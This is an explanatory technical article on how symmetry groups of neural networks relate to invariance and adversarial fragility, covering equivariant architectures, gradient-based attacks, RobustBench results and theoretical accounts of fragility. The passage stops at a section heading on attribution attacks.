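# Symmetry groups of neural networks and what they show about invariance and adversarial fragility

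## What symmetry groups and adversarial perturbations are

A symmetry group of a neural network is a set of transformations of its input that leave its output unchanged. Combining or reversing transformations in the set always gives another transformation in the set. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, or weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. The standard case here is an image classifier, which takes an array of pixel values, computes a score for each possible label, and predicts the label with the highest score.

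An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that is chosen to cause an error but doesn't change the correct answer. Szegedy and colleagues described such perturbations for image classifiers in 2013, and many are too faint for a person to notice.

Symmetries and adversarial perturbations both describe how a network's output responds to changes in its input. A symmetry transforms the input, possibly by a large amount, without changing the output. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input that changes the prediction. A network with many symmetries may still have many adversarial perturbations, depending on which symmetries it has.

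### Groups, actions and orbits

A group is a set with a rule for composing any two of its elements into an element of the same set. How a longer composition is bracketed must not matter, one element (the identity) must do nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The rotations of a square picture by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. Rotating by 180 degrees and then by 90 is the same as rotating by 270, and rotating by 270 degrees undoes a rotation by 90.

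A group action connects these abstract elements to data. It is a rule for how each element g transforms an input x into gx, such that applying h and then g has the same effect as applying their composition gh. In a four-pixel image with a, b in the top row and c, d in the bottom row, a quarter turn anticlockwise puts b, d on top and a, c below. A shift by one column puts b, a on top and d, c below, if pixels that leave one side return on the other. Without this wrap-around, a shift would lose pixels and have no inverse, so statements about shifts of real photographs usually hold only if effects at the edges are ignored.

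The orbit of x is the set of all inputs that the group's transformations can produce from x. Under quarter turns, a two-by-two image with one bright corner has an orbit of four images, a two-by-two checkerboard has an orbit of two, and a uniform grey image has an orbit of one.

A function f is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every g, so it takes a single value on each orbit. Mean brightness is invariant under both turns and shifts. A function is equivariant if f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x), where ρ(g) is the way g acts on the output. The position of the brightest pixel is equivariant because it turns with the image. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) leaves every output unchanged.

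Quarter turns come in isolated steps, but rotations of the plane by arbitrary angles form a continuous group, or Lie group, and one matrix is enough to describe all of it. Let A be the 2×2 matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and let I be the identity matrix. The exponential of tA is the power series

exp(tA) = I + tA + t²A²/2! + t³A³/3! + …

Since A² = −I, the even terms add up to (cos t)I and the odd terms to (sin t)A. Their sum is the matrix with rows (cos t, −sin t) and (sin t, cos t), which is rotation by the angle t. A is a generator of the group, and the generators of a group make up its Lie algebra. For small t, exp(tA)x is close to x + tAx, so Ax is the direction in which the group first moves x.

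Continuous groups can perturb an input by arbitrarily small amounts. Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2025) prove in *Algebraic Adversarial Attacks on Explainability Models* that, for any input and any tolerance, a Lie group of matrices contains transformations other than the identity that move the input by less than that tolerance. The group of quarter turns lacks this property because its smallest rotation, apart from the identity, is 90 degrees.

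### Building a symmetry into a network

Geometric deep learning is a research programme that derives network architectures from the symmetries of their inputs. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a book-length account of it, starts from the problem that a linear function f invariant under a finite group can depend only on the average of its input's transformed copies. Because f is invariant, f(x) equals the average of f(gx) over all g in the group, which by linearity equals f applied to the average of all the gx. For an image under shifts, the averaged image is a flat field of the mean colour, so f can depend only on that colour.

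The way out is to postpone invariance. The blueprint in *Geometric Deep Learning* stacks linear equivariant layers B, nonlinearities σ that act on each position separately, and local pooling steps P that coarsen the grid, and puts one invariant global pooling step at the end. With two linear layers the network is

f = (global pooling) ∘ σ₂ ∘ B₂ ∘ P₁ ∘ σ₁ ∘ B₁,

read from right to left. A typical nonlinearity is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Applying it to every pixel and then moving the pixels about gives the same result as moving them first, so it preserves equivariance. The familiar convolutional network fits the scheme with shifts as its group, and a network on graphs fits it with reorderings of the nodes.

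*Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter, notes that a single layer that isn't equivariant breaks the guarantee for the whole network. Local pooling is a common cause. If a pooling step keeps only every second pixel, its output is equivariant to shifts by an even number of pixels but not by an odd number.

Ordinary convolution also fails for rotations. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, say 3×3 weights, across the image and records how strongly the patch at each position matches. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) shows that filtering a turned image gives the same result as filtering the original image with the filter turned the opposite way, then turning the output. This generally differs from the turned output of the original filter. But if a layer holds every filter in all four 90-degree orientations, each response to the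 turned image already appears in the original image's map for another orientation.

This is the idea of the group-equivariant convolutional network, or G-CNN. For the group of shifts and quarter turns, which crystallographers call p4, the first layer computes

[x ⋆ ψ](r, t) = Σ_y x(y) ψ(r⁻¹(y − t)),

where ψ is the filter, r one of the four turns, t a position and y runs over the pixels. One filter with nine weights thus produces four feature maps, for which an ordinary layer would need four separate filters and 36 weights. When the input makes a quarter turn, each of the four maps makes a quarter turn and moves one place along the cycle of orientations. In later layers the input already has four maps per channel, so each filter has four 3×3 slices for each channel, and turning the filter means turning the slices and moving them along the cycle as well. Pooling over the four orientations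 and over all positions at the end makes the output invariant. There is little freedom to do this differently, since a linear map between such feature maps is equivariant if and only if it is a group convolution, a theorem that *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) recounts.

Cohen and Welling tested the design on 62,000 randomly rotated handwritten digits. Their network had half as many filters per layer as an ordinary network, to keep the number of parameters about the same, and its error rate was 2.28%, compared with 5.03% for the ordinary network. A variant that discarded orientation early, by pooling over orientations after every layer, had an error rate of 3.21%. Their explanation is that a network cannot check whether parts are arranged correctly once the features for those parts no longer encode their pose. On CIFAR-10, a set of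 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, they replaced the ordinary convolutions of a 44-layer network with ones equivariant to shifts, quarter turns and mirror reflections. The error rate fell from 9.45% to 6.46%, even though the objects photographed are mostly upright. All these error rates are for test images without adversarial perturbations.

### Norm balls and the robust radius

Researchers define "small" by choosing a norm, which measures the length of a perturbation δ, and a budget ε, which is the maximum length allowed. The norm ball around x is the set of all inputs x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the length of δ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and under the ℓ2 norm, it is the ordinary Euclidean length. A common choice is the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

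Norm balls are convenient, but they match human judgement poorly. Shifting a picture of a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some pixel values by the full 255 steps. The shifted picture lies far outside the ball, though a viewer would hardly notice the difference.

The robust radius of an input is the distance from it to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. If the radius exceeds ε, no perturbation of size ε or less can change the prediction. The radius does not depend on whether the prediction is correct. A network that gives every image the same label has an infinite robust radius at every input, and every transformation of the input is a symmetry of that network.

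### Symmetries of the task, the function and the parameters

The word "symmetry" has three uses in this literature, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A task symmetry is a transformation that leaves the correct answer unchanged, so it depends on the problem and not on any network. *Geometric Deep Learning* gives the example of tissue slides, which a technician may put under the microscope either way up, so mirror images are equivalent. A mirrored road sign may mean something else. Most task symmetries have no simple description. For example, swapping any two inputs with the same correct label and leaving everything else alone is a task symmetry. In the lecture *Geometric Priors*, Bronstein (2024) sets the exercise of proving that someone who knew all the task symmetries would need only one labelled example per class. In practice, people know a few, such as shifts,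 and build those into their networks.

A symmetry of a network's function is a transformation of the inputs that leaves the output of one particular trained network unchanged. Simpson and colleagues define a symmetry group of a network F as a group acting on the inputs such that F(gx) = F(x) for every g and x. Designers can build in such symmetries, as in a G-CNN, or they can arise unintentionally from the weights, in which case one can sometimes compute them from the weights.

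A parameter symmetry changes the weights and leaves the function alone. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units,

f(x₁, x₂) = v₁ ReLU(w₁x₁) + v₂ ReLU(w₂x₂).

Swapping the two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, only reorders the sum, so the output doesn't change. Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing v₁ by 10 doesn't change it either, because ReLU(10z) = 10 ReLU(z). *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* notes that such symmetries matter for optimisation and model averaging.

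Parameter symmetries cannot affect robustness. The robust radius depends only on which inputs receive which labels, and a parameter symmetry doesn't change those labels, so every radius and every adversarial perturbation stays the same. However, a parameter symmetry can change an estimate of robustness computed from the weights. If all four weights above are 1, multiplying the norms of the two layers gives a bound of √2, about 1.4, on the network's sensitivity. After the rescaling by 10, the same method gives about 10, even though the function is identical.

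### Oversensitivity and excessive invariance

The symmetries of the task and those of the function can disagree in two ways. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines both failures using an oracle, meaning whoever or whatever supplies the correct label. In oversensitivity, the network's prediction changes although the oracle's label does not, and adversarial perturbations exploit this. In excessive invariance, the network's output stays the same when the oracle's label changes, so an attacker can alter an image's content without changing the prediction.

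Jacobsen and colleagues use a synthetic task in which the two kinds of change are easy to tell apart. Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 10, and the label identifies the sphere. Rotation is a task symmetry, but scaling is not. In a two-dimensional version with circles, a single classifier can fail both ways, for example by outputting "outer" whenever |x₁| > 2 and ignoring x₂.

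- The point (2.01, 9.80) lies on the outer circle, and the classifier gets it right. A rotation by 0.002 radians moves it to a point with x₁ ≈ 1.99, still on the outer circle, and the answer flips to "inner".
- The point (0, 1) lies on the inner circle. Sliding it to (0, 10) takes it to the outer circle, and the answer remains "inner".

Shifts along x₂ form a symmetry group of this classifier, but the task requires invariance to rotation, which invariance to x₂ cannot replace. Jacobsen and colleagues add that, once perturbations may be of any size, the same misclassified input can count as either failure, depending on the starting point it is compared with. The point (0, 10) is an excessive-invariance error relative to (0, 1), and an oversensitivity error relative to (10, 0), which the classifier labels correctly.

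### Attacks as tests

Computing the exact robust radius of a large network usually takes too much computation, so researchers instead use attacks, which search for adversarial perturbations. Finding one proves that the radius is no larger than that perturbation, but failing to find one proves nothing, because a better attack might succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and stronger attacks give tighter bounds.

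The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss, which is the training measure of error, with respect to the input, and moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

For a linear score, this is the best possible ℓ∞ attack, and high dimension helps the attacker because many small changes add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each has a weight of ±0.01, changing every value by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score increases it by about 0.96.

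Real networks are not linear, so projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times at a smaller size, returning to the nearest point in the norm ball whenever it leaves the ball. The main defence, adversarial training, runs PGD on the training inputs and trains the network to classify the perturbed inputs correctly.

Both attacks rely on the gradient, and a defence can make the gradient useless to them without moving the decision boundary. For example, suppose a two-class network's score is positive for one label and negative for the other. Adding a final step that replaces the score with +1 or −1 according to its sign changes no prediction and no robust radius, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. FGSM then returns the original image, PGD stays wherever it started, and measured robustness rises to nearly the clean accuracy. This is called gradient masking. Randomness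 can have a similar effect by making the gradient noisy. This is a particular hazard for symmetry-based defences because some of them average predictions over randomly drawn rotations or shifts.

AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning, guards against the cruder forms of this. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists three of them: two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes and different losses, and Square Attack, which queries the network's scores and uses no gradient. The fourth, FAB, looks for the closest point on the decision boundary.

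RobustBench, the public leaderboard built around AutoAttack, accepts only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop when they classify, because defences outside these limits often only hamper gradient-based attacks. It also invites adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs with full knowledge of the defence and which remain a more demanding check than AutoAttack. New adaptive attacks have broken several defences that their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks of their own.

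### Benchmark results in 2026

AutoAttack was still the standard test in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) calls it the standard, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for it alongside FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and one other attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) used 100-step PGD and AutoAttack to test its robust classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

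*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the fullest tally, comparing all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench tracks with ordinary models. The table gives the model with the highest AutoAttack accuracy on each track, and the best clean accuracy of any ordinary model on the same data.

| Track | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
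| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

Under the ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack makes the best model misclassify about one in five of the images it otherwise classifies correctly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and about two in five on CIFAR-100. Robust models are also less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compares them with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture and finds an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the track. About half of those comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

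The newest RobustBench entry in Bunzel's count dates from 2024, so progress on these tracks seems to have slowed. In a 2025 conference paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10, within a third of a point of the top figure. They used a different architecture and a large supply of synthetic training images.

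The top four figures warrant some caution. They all belong to MeanSparse, a method that replaces a network's internal features with their mean when they deviate from it only slightly. This replacement makes the output constant near the mean, which is an obvious target for an adaptive attack, and Bunzel's numbers come from AutoAttack alone. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranks other models first on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, possibly because RobustBench uses each model's best known robust accuracy, including under adaptive attacks, while Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack score.

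## What a known symmetry implies about a network's sensitivity

If a network's output is exactly invariant under a continuous group, its gradient has no component along the orbit. If the transformations also preserve distances, the network is equally sensitive at every point of an orbit. Neither fact limits how large the gradient can be, and for images the first fact rules out gradient components in very few directions.

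### The gradient is orthogonal to the orbit

Let f be one of the network's scores, or the difference between two of them, and suppose that f(exp(tA)x) = f(x) for every t, where A is a generator. The left side doesn't change with t, so its derivative is zero. At t = 0 the chain rule gives

∇f(x) · Ax = 0.

The directions Ax for all the generators A make up the tangent space of the orbit at x. If an invariant function f is differentiable at x, its gradient there is perpendicular to the orbit. A ReLU network is differentiable almost everywhere. For rotations of the plane and x = (3, 4), Ax is (−4, 3), so the gradient of f at x must be a multiple of (3, 4).

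For a small perturbation δ, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ, so a step along the tangent to the orbit has no first-order effect on the output. It may still have a second-order effect, because a straight step leaves a curved orbit. For example, a step of 0.1·Ax from (3, 4), which has length 5, ends at (2.6, 4.3), which has length 5.025.

### Sensitivity is equal along an orbit

An action preserves distances if gx and gy are always as far apart as x and y. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) assumes that the group's action preserves distances and notes that this covers most cases of practical interest. Quarter turns and wrap-around shifts only move pixel values to new positions, so they preserve both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances. Scaling preserves neither, and rotating vectors by 45 degrees preserves only ℓ2 distances. For example, that rotation takes (1, 0) to about (0.71,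 0.71), which has the same ℓ2 length but a smaller ℓ∞ length.

Suppose g acts as an orthogonal matrix R. Differentiating f(Rx) = f(x) with respect to x gives Rᵀ∇f(Rx) = ∇f(x), and so

∇f(Rx) = R∇f(x).

When a symmetry of the network rotates or reflects the input, it does the same to the gradient, whose ℓ2 length stays the same. *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (2024) proves this as a lemma and uses it to show that gradient descent on the input of an invariant function preserves any symmetry the input already has. By the same reasoning, if a classifier is invariant to mirror reflection and a PGD attack starts from a perfectly mirror-symmetric image without random noise, every image it produces is also mirror-symmetric.

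The robust radius is the same at x and gx. Suppose x + δ gets a different label from x. By invariance, g(x + δ) has the same label as x + δ, and gx has the same label as x, so g(x + δ) and gx also have different labels. The distance between them is ‖δ‖, because g preserves distances. Hence the robust radius at gx is no larger than at x, and the same argument with g⁻¹ shows that it is no smaller. If an attacker finds a perturbation that changes a rotation-invariant network's label for an upright photograph, rotating the perturbation gives one of the same size that works on the rotated photograph.

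When the action changes distances, the robust radii change too. For example, if f(2x) = f(x) for every x, the robust radius at 2x is twice the radius at x.

These results concern only equality within an orbit, which holds whether a classifier's robust radius is 0.001 everywhere or 10 everywhere.

### How many directions a symmetry fixes

The tangent space of an orbit has at most as many dimensions as the group. A 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Rotations form a one-dimensional group, and horizontal and vertical shifts add two dimensions, so invariance to all three forces the gradient to be zero in at most 3 of the 3,072 directions and leaves at least 3,069 unconstrained. If a gradient pointed in a random direction, removing its component in three given directions would reduce its squared length by about 0.1% on average.

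Even this count overstates what most networks get, because it assumes rotations by any angle and shifts by any fraction of a pixel. Whole-pixel shifts with wrap-around, combined with quarter turns, form a finite group of 4,096 transformations. Its orbits consist of isolated points, so this invariance doesn't fix the gradient in any direction at a typical image. The exceptions are images that are themselves symmetric, which photographs almost never are. If a quarter turn R leaves an image x unchanged, then ∇f(x) = R∇f(x), so the gradient must have the same fourfold symmetry, which confines it to a 768-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional input space.

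Counting dimensions treats all directions as equally dangerous, but they aren't. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) derives a small subspace from an algebraic expansion of the network and tests whether adversarial perturbations lie in it. Removing the part of each perturbation inside that subspace cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension cut it only to 25.42%. A few well-chosen directions can therefore matter a great deal. But the task determines the tangent directions of rotations and shifts, and there is no general reason to expect an attack on a particular network to use them. If it doesn't, the random subspace is the better guide to the effect of removing those directions.

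### A rotation-invariant function that is arbitrarily fragile

A larger group doesn't solve the problem either. Consider

f(x) = sin(K‖x‖),

and let the sign of f decide between two classes. This function is invariant to every rotation of the whole 3,072-dimensional input space, a group with more than 4.7 million dimensions. The orbits are spheres of dimension 3,071, so just one direction is left, the one pointing away from the origin. The gradient is

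∇f(x) = K cos(K‖x‖) · x/‖x‖,

whose length can be as large as K. The decision boundaries are spheres π/K apart, so outside a tiny ball around the origin no input has a robust radius above π/(2K).

With pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical photograph of this size has an ℓ2 length of around 28. If K = 100, brightening or darkening it by less than 0.06% is enough to change the prediction. That perturbation has a length of at most 0.016, about a thirtieth of the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10. Setting K = 0.001 makes the function very insensitive but leaves its symmetries unchanged, so the robustness here depends on K, which the symmetry group does not determine.

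### The theorems in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that equivariant layers make a network more robust without adversarial training, but the two theorems they offer in support, both about the gradient, do not establish this.

Theorem 1 is about the margin between the predicted class c and another class j, which is f_c(x) − f_j(x). The claim is that if the group acts on inputs and outputs by norm-preserving matrices, the margin's gradient has the same norm at x and at gx. For an invariant classifier this is the equality derived above, and it is correct. The theorem allows more general equivariant outputs, though, and there it is false. The proof assumes that g multiplies each score by +1 or −1, and its last step works only if both scores get the same sign. For a counterexample, take a single input x, let g send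 x to −x, and set

f_c(x) = x²/2 + 10, f_j(x) = x.

Then g leaves f_c unchanged and reverses the sign of f_j, which the proof allows. The margin's gradient is x − 1, which is 0 at x = 1 and −2 at x = −1.

The last step of the proof also equates the largest gradient norm in a neighbourhood of the orbit with the norm at x itself. This fails for the function sin(K‖x‖), whose gradient is zero at ‖x‖ = π/(2K) but has norm close to K a short distance away.

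For invariant classifiers, a correct version of Theorem 1 implies that robustness estimates are equal along an orbit. CLEVER, for example, estimates the robust radius by dividing the margin by the largest gradient norm nearby, so if both are the same at x and gx, the estimate is too. Nothing in the theorem makes that estimate larger than an ordinary network's, although Wang and colleagues conclude that equivariant networks get "tighter" bounds from CLEVER. They exempt their scale-equivariant layers from Theorem 1 because scaling changes distances.

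Theorem 2 splits a perturbation into a part δ_G tangent to the orbit and a part δ_⊥ perpendicular to it. According to the theorem, the perpendicular part changes the gradient much more:

‖∇f(x + δ_⊥) − ∇f(x)‖ ≫ ‖∇f(x + δ_G) − ∇f(x)‖.

The function f(x) = ‖x‖²/2 is invariant to every rotation. Its gradient is x, so a step δ in any direction changes the gradient by exactly δ. The function g(x) = ‖x‖ is also invariant to every rotation, but its gradient changes more along the tangent, the direction in which a small rotation moves x, than it does outward. Away from the origin, this gradient is the unit vector x/‖x‖. At x = (1, 0), a step of 0.1 outward doesn't change that vector, and a step of 0.1 along the tangent changes it by about 0.1.

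The proof has three errors. The first is treating x + δ_G as a point on the orbit, although a straight step leaves a curved orbit. The second is inferring equal gradients from equal gradient norms, when the gradient at gx is a rotated copy of the gradient at x. The third is concluding that the gradient changes a lot off the orbit from the fact that symmetry doesn't constrain it there, which doesn't follow.

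A supporting lemma has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues claim that the average of ∇f(gx) over the group is much closer to ∇f(x) than the gradient at a perturbed input is. For f(x) = ‖x‖²/2 in the plane with quarter turns, the four gradients cancel, so their average is zero and differs from ∇f(x) by the length of x. A small perturbation δ changes the gradient only by the length of δ. An attacker would use a different gradient anyway. Differentiating an orbit-averaged function requires turning each gradient back before averaging, and for an invariant f this returns ∇f(x).

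A valid version of Theorem 2 would compare changes in the output. Suppose f is invariant under a continuous group, and its gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance. A tangent step of length s then changes f by at most Ms²/2, because the first-order term is zero. A step of length s in the direction of the gradient changes f by at least ‖∇f(x)‖s − Ms²/2. The tangent step therefore changes f less whenever s < ‖∇f(x)‖/M. Assuming a bound M is restrictive, because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off.

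Such a result would show where an invariant network is insensitive, but not how sensitive it is elsewhere. Guaranteeing robustness requires an upper bound L on the gradient in every direction throughout a ball around x. The robust radius is then at least the margin divided by L, or the ball's radius if that is smaller. L has to come from the weights or the training method, not from symmetry. Wang and colleagues nearly concede this when they describe equivariant networks as "remaining susceptible to orthogonal, adversarial" directions, but they then credit equivariance with reducing sensitivity to those same perturbations.

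Their rotation-equivariant layers use quarter turns, so the orbits have no tangent directions and δ_G is always zero. Theorem 2 therefore gives no useful comparison for the networks they tested, and it cannot explain why some of those networks resisted FGSM and PGD better than ordinary ones.

### Where fragile directions can come from

If symmetry leaves thousands of directions free, it matters what initialisation and training do in them.

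Networks can be fragile before any training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) considers networks whose first layer is a convolution with random weights and whose inputs have n positions with d channels each. Suppose that d is even and that every activation function is odd, meaning σ(−z) = −σ(z). Then, for any fixed input x and any τ > 0, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32), either the output at x is exactly zero or its sign flips within a distance of τ‖x‖/√(d − 2) from x. With 10,000 channels and τ = 10, this distance is about 10% of the input's length, and the probability is at least 91%. The distance is shorter for typical inputs.

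The later layers can be almost anything with odd activations. They can include an average over all positions, which makes the network shift-invariant apart from edge effects. So weight sharing and shift invariance don't prevent this fragility.

The proof relies on a symmetry of the weights' distribution, not of any one network. Rotating the channels at every position in the same way doesn't change the distribution of the random first layer, so x is statistically no different from any other point on its orbit under those rotations. Because the activations are odd and −x is on the orbit, the output is positive and negative on equal shares of the orbit. By an isoperimetric inequality, almost every point in a high-dimensional rotation group is close to any set that fills half of the group, so x is almost certainly close to inputs where the output has the opposite sign. The theorem requires many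 channels, so it doesn't apply directly to colour photographs, which have only three. Daniely also proves a version for ReLU networks of fixed depth, again for many channels.

Trained networks aren't random, but parts of them may be. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study the network

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x)

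with d inputs and m hidden units, where the sign of N(x) is the predicted class. The first-layer weights wᵢ start as random Gaussian vectors with variance 1/d per entry. Training changes only these, and the output weights uᵢ stay at ±1/√m. All the data lie in a linear subspace P, which leaves ℓ dimensions orthogonal to it.

The gradient of the training loss with respect to wᵢ is a weighted sum of training inputs. These inputs all lie in P, so every update does too, and the part of wᵢ orthogonal to P keeps its random initial value throughout training. For example, if a pixel is black (zero) in every training image, the weights attached to it never change. They have no effect on normal data, but an attacker can brighten the pixel to make them affect the output.

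At any x in P with k active hidden units, Melamed and colleagues prove that the part of the input gradient orthogonal to P has length at least

√(kℓ/(2md)),

with probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16). They also measured how nearly CIFAR-10 fits this picture, and found that 216 directions account for 95% of its variance. If those 216 directions were the whole of P and half of the units were active, the orthogonal gradient would be at least 0.48. For an input with N(x) = 1, extrapolating in a straight line suggests that a perturbation of length 2 or so would flip the sign, while the input itself has length 55 if its entries are around 1.

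A large gradient doesn't prove that such a perturbation exists, so a second theorem constructs one. Its direction is the same for every input in P, up to sign. If N(x) is positive, the perturbation raises the inputs of hidden units with negative output weights and doesn't raise the inputs of the others. It flips the sign of the output with high probability, and its length is at most

8√2 · N(x) · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

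where k′ is the number of active units whose output weights have the opposite sign to N(x). When ℓ is a fixed fraction of d and k′ a fixed fraction of m, the bound depends only on N(x), while the typical length of an input grows as √d.

This theorem is much weaker at realistic sizes. It requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)log(m²d), where the logarithm is taken as natural, so a network with 3,072 inputs can have at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues call this requirement a limitation of their proof technique. The constants are also loose. With N(x) = 1 and a quarter of the units counting towards k′, the bound is about 47, nearly the norm of the input. The theorem is convincing about the mechanism and how it scales with dimension, but it doesn't predict an actual image classifier's robust radius.

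A network with N(x + v) = N(x) for every v orthogonal to P would have none of this fragility. It would be invariant to an ℓ-dimensional group of translations, so its gradient would be zero in all ℓ of those directions. The training data are consistent with this symmetry, but plain gradient descent never moves the relevant weights towards it.

Starting from smaller weights does bring the network closer, as does L2 regularisation, which multiplies the leftover weights by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. If ηλ = 0.0001, they fall to about 1% of their initial size after 46,000 steps. Melamed and colleagues also trained three-layer networks, one of them on handwritten digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Shrinking the initial first-layer weights increased the distance to the decision boundary for unrestricted attacks and for attacks orthogonal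 to the data. The distance barely changed for attacks within the data subspace, so leftover weights can't be the only source of fragility.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that this mechanism disappears if training runs to convergence. The trained part of the weights keeps growing while the leftover part stays fixed, so the leftover part eventually becomes negligible by comparison. In the bound above, N(x) increases, so the attacker needs an ever larger perturbation.

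The objection is right about the limit, but training may take a very long time to get close to it. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) analyses a network with one input, two ReLU units and two training points. Gradient descent moves the decision boundary towards the most robust position, halfway between the points, but for almost every initialisation the remaining distance shrinks only as 1/ln t after t steps. Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The weights in this example grow in proportion to ln t. If they grow at a similar rate in the setting with low-dimensional data, the leftover weights would matter for any realistic length of training.

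Some evidence suggests that traces of the initial weights survive in other networks too. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, measured how small changes to the initial weights affect the final ones. Training left changes in a large set of directions almost unmodified. These changes had virtually no effect on outputs for ordinary data, but they affected outputs for inputs far from it. Adversarially perturbed inputs are close to ordinary data, so this is only indirect support.

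Haldar and colleagues propose a different source of fragility that does persist after convergence, in a model where training updates both layers. Their data form clusters, each with a small random offset in the directions orthogonal to the signal. Because the offsets help identify the clusters, the network learns to use them, and an attacker can then imitate them. As the number of orthogonal dimensions grows, the ℓ2 size of the necessary perturbation stays roughly constant, but its ℓ∞ size goes to zero because the attacker can spread it over more coordinates.

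Their experiments fit this account. They trained classifiers to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. Accuracy was about 99%, and the number of dimensions in which the data really vary stayed near 30 by one estimate, but robustness to ℓ∞ attacks fell as the resolution rose. But a fixed ℓ∞ budget allows a perturbation five times as long in ℓ2 norm at 320 pixels as at 64, so some loss of robustness was expected whatever the network had learned. Padding handwritten digits with a uniform grey border is a cleaner test, because it adds dimensions without adding information. Padding also reduced the size of the ℓ2 perturbation needed to change the classification, up to a point.

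Real images don't lie exactly in a subspace. They vary a little in many directions, so training does change the corresponding weights, but slowly. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024), shows for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks that this slowness can itself cause fragility. The loss is steepest in the directions where the data vary most, and this limits the step size. If the variance in another direction is 10,000 times smaller, learning there takes roughly 10,000 times as many steps.

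This does harm when the classes overlap in the high-variance features. Their example is telling birds from insects by wing length, which varies a lot, and by whether the animal has a beak. Wing length is enough in most cases but fails for hummingbirds and large insects, so a robust classifier also needs the beak. Gradient descent is slow to learn that feature, and until it does, the boundary can separate the training data perfectly and still run very close to some of the points. In their experiments, robustness improved greatly with longer training and with second-order optimisers, which correct for differences in steepness, but batch normalisation limited the gains.

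The theorem about leftover weights holds only for flat subspaces, and Melamed and colleagues pose its extension to curved data as an open problem. Curvature also causes difficulty in practice. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) applies the flat analysis to text and points out that standard linear methods can mistake directions that lead away from curved data for directions along which the data vary.

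## Computing a network's symmetries from its weights

The first layer of most networks multiplies the input by a weight matrix W. If W maps a direction to zero, moving the input in that direction cannot change the output, so the movement is an exact symmetry. Anyone who has the weights can compute these symmetries with ordinary linear algebra, though they are usually unrelated to the task.

In *Algebraic Adversarial Attacks on Integrated Gradients*, Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2024) proposed attacks that use such symmetries to change the explanation of a prediction while keeping the prediction exactly the same. Their 2025 paper extends the theory and adds experiments. The attacks work on one popular family of explanation methods, although the effect is proportional to the size of the perturbation and the published examples allow very large perturbations. Simpson and colleagues also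 claim to attack another family, but the same symmetries do not change the explanations those methods produce.

### Attribution methods and attacks on them

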